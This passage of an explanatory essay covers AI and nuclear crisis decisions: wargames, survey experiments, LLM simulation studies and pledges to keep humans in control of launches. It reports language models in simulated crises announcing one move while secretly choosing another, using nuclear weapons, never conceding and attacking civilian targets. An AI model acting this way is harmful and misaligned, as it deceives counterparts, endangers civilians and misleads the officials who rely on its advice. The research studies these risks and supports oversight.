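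Iran's civil aviation authority later reported that the crew had moved the missile battery and failed to realign its radar. The bearings were wrong by about 105 degrees, so an aircraft climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching the city. According to the same investigation, the operator's orders did not allow him to fire without a reply from headquarters. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, complained that Iran had produced no hard evidence for its account.

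If the account is right, the rules already required the operator to wait if no reply came, and the operator fired anyway. Ten seconds was too little time for the crew to discover that the radar was misaligned, but officials had four hours to close the airspace to civilian flights. The American attack that the crew feared never came. A more anxious crew near a border could have made the same mistake with a foreign military aircraft, and the other government would then have had to decide whether the attack was deliberate.

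### How people react to machines in a crisis

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame of a conventional conflict with autonomous weapons. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they increased it to signal resolve. The speed of the systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended.

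The players' choice makes sense as a threat, because an opponent is less likely to think a government is bluffing if it has given up the chance to hesitate. But it also removes the pause in which either side could back down. RAND calls the study exploratory, and a single wargame can show that such a sequence is possible but not how often it would happen. The researchers also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

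In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested how more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public responded to automated threats. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that an automated system would carry out the threat, and others read that people would. Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat. It made the politicians nine points more willing to back down, although on average they did not find the threat more believable.

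These effects are modest. The researchers also told participants that the automated system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemies that it had one, probably without showing them the code, and would have good reason to bluff. Still, the result suggests that some leaders could see an advantage in having no time to reconsider.

Accidents can also lead to a crisis. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts thought retaliation was more justified when a rival's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed American troops than when the accident involved only human operators. A government whose drone malfunctions may therefore increase the risk of retaliation by blaming the software.

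In the other experiment, experts were less willing to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. That caution could slow a hasty response to a false alarm, but it could also delay a response to a real attack. Both findings come from surveys answered without time pressure or lives at risk, and the experts' distrust may have faded as AI became common at work.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

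In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

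Nine games had no explicit deadline, though all stopped at 40 turns. The other 12 set a time limit as part of the story. The table leaves out three games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game, Claude was winning on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, even when it was losing.

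The game's rules explain part of this. A side gained territory by choosing a more forceful action than its opponent, and a large enough lead ended the game. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn. A nuclear strike on the last turn could therefore win outright, and the victim would have no turn left to retaliate. Real leaders have no last turn, and fear of what would follow a nuclear strike is a large part of what deters them.

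The models also went through the same reasoning steps each turn with a deadline as they did in the other games, so the results show how they responded to a last chance to avoid defeat rather than to a shortage of time to think. Payne acknowledges that the deadline was tied to particular scenarios, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. An experiment on haste would keep the scenario fixed and limit how much the model could read or reason before answering.

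Payne's treatment of accidents is more realistic. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of going one to three steps further than the model had chosen, and only the side responsible was told that it was an accident. At a 10% risk, a side that takes ten such actions has a 65% chance of at least one accident. GPT-5.2 twice chose an extreme action short of all-out war, and each time an accident turned it into all-out war. Leaders who rely on careful brinkmanship face a similar risk, however well they judge each step.

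A larger study found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios in thousands of variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, although nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so a difference in model version cannot explain the contrast. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, whereas Payne's models had to win a long contest.

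The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues put the same escalation question to a model five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, some answers were nuclear and others were not. An official who asked only once could not know that the answers varied. The answers also differed by the country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

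Even the language of the question can change a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave models nine fixed rounds of a worsening crisis and asked them to choose only the tenth and final move. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Similar problems appear below the nuclear level. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises of 14 turns each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and counted attacks on purely civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid.

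| Model | Crises with at least one attack on a civilian target | Average number of such attacks per crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 |

For attacks on civilian sites and sites with both civilian and military uses, the average expected number of civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the crisis to 27.7 in the last five, even though the models were under no time pressure. But half of the 30 available actions were attacks, which may have made the models more likely to choose them. The casualty figures are also rough values that Drinkall assigned to each type of target, and all three models are now old.

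Games between models are useful evidence about software that a military staff might consult. They can show that a model's advice changes with a deadline, a country's name or a repeated question, and a defence ministry could run the same tests on a system before buying it. The games are poor evidence about how governments behave, because a model cannot die in the war it starts and no minister or general in the game can refuse its order. They also offer little basis for comparing models with people. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their scenarios, though they cite an earlier wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

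The games would become more relevant to real crises if leaders on both sides relied on such models for advice. Even then, the result would depend on the questions officials asked and whether they doubted the answers, as the experts in the Carnegie workshop did.

### Promises to keep people in control

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having made some promise of this kind. The promises differ in scope. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, which also covered some of the work that comes before a decision.

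95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026, 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The nuclear-armed states have not joined that commitment, so the appeal does not bind them. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported the same month that the three largest nuclear powers would hold talks.

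Traditional arms control is in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. Perry World House thinks that a deal on AI and nuclear weapons may now be easier to reach than other nuclear agreements. One reason may be that a government gives up little by promising not to automate launches if it never meant to automate them.

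Schwartz and Horowitz propose turning the informal understanding between the United States and China into a binding ban on automated launch, which more countries would join and write into their own laws. They admit that inspectors could hardly verify compliance, since a computer that can launch missiles may look much like one that cannot. Under a public treaty, a country would still face heavier consequences for breaking its promise or threatening to break it.

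Even if states fully kept a ban on automated launch, it would not restrict most uses of AI. Amoroso and colleagues note that nuclear states have not ruled out using AI to detect missile launches, spot preparations for a launch or select a response. RAND pointed out in an earlier paper that an AI unconnected to the launchers could still advise people on escalation. A president could therefore make the final decision personally, in six minutes, using an AI warning and an AI-ranked list of options. The promises also set no minimum decision time and do not cover conventional attacks on radars or command posts that could make the other side fear for its nuclear forces.

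Governments could fill part of this gap by agreeing, for example, not to report an alarm to a president as a confirmed attack until people have compared the raw data from two different kinds of sensor, as NORAD's officers did in 1979. But radar confirmation takes time, and a state that fears a strike from a nearby submarine might refuse to wait for it.

Horowitz also suggests an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It would give armed forces a regular forum for sharing information about the systems they deploy, and could include a channel for reporting accidents quickly. The other government would then have a report before it chose how to respond, though it would still have to decide whether to believe it.
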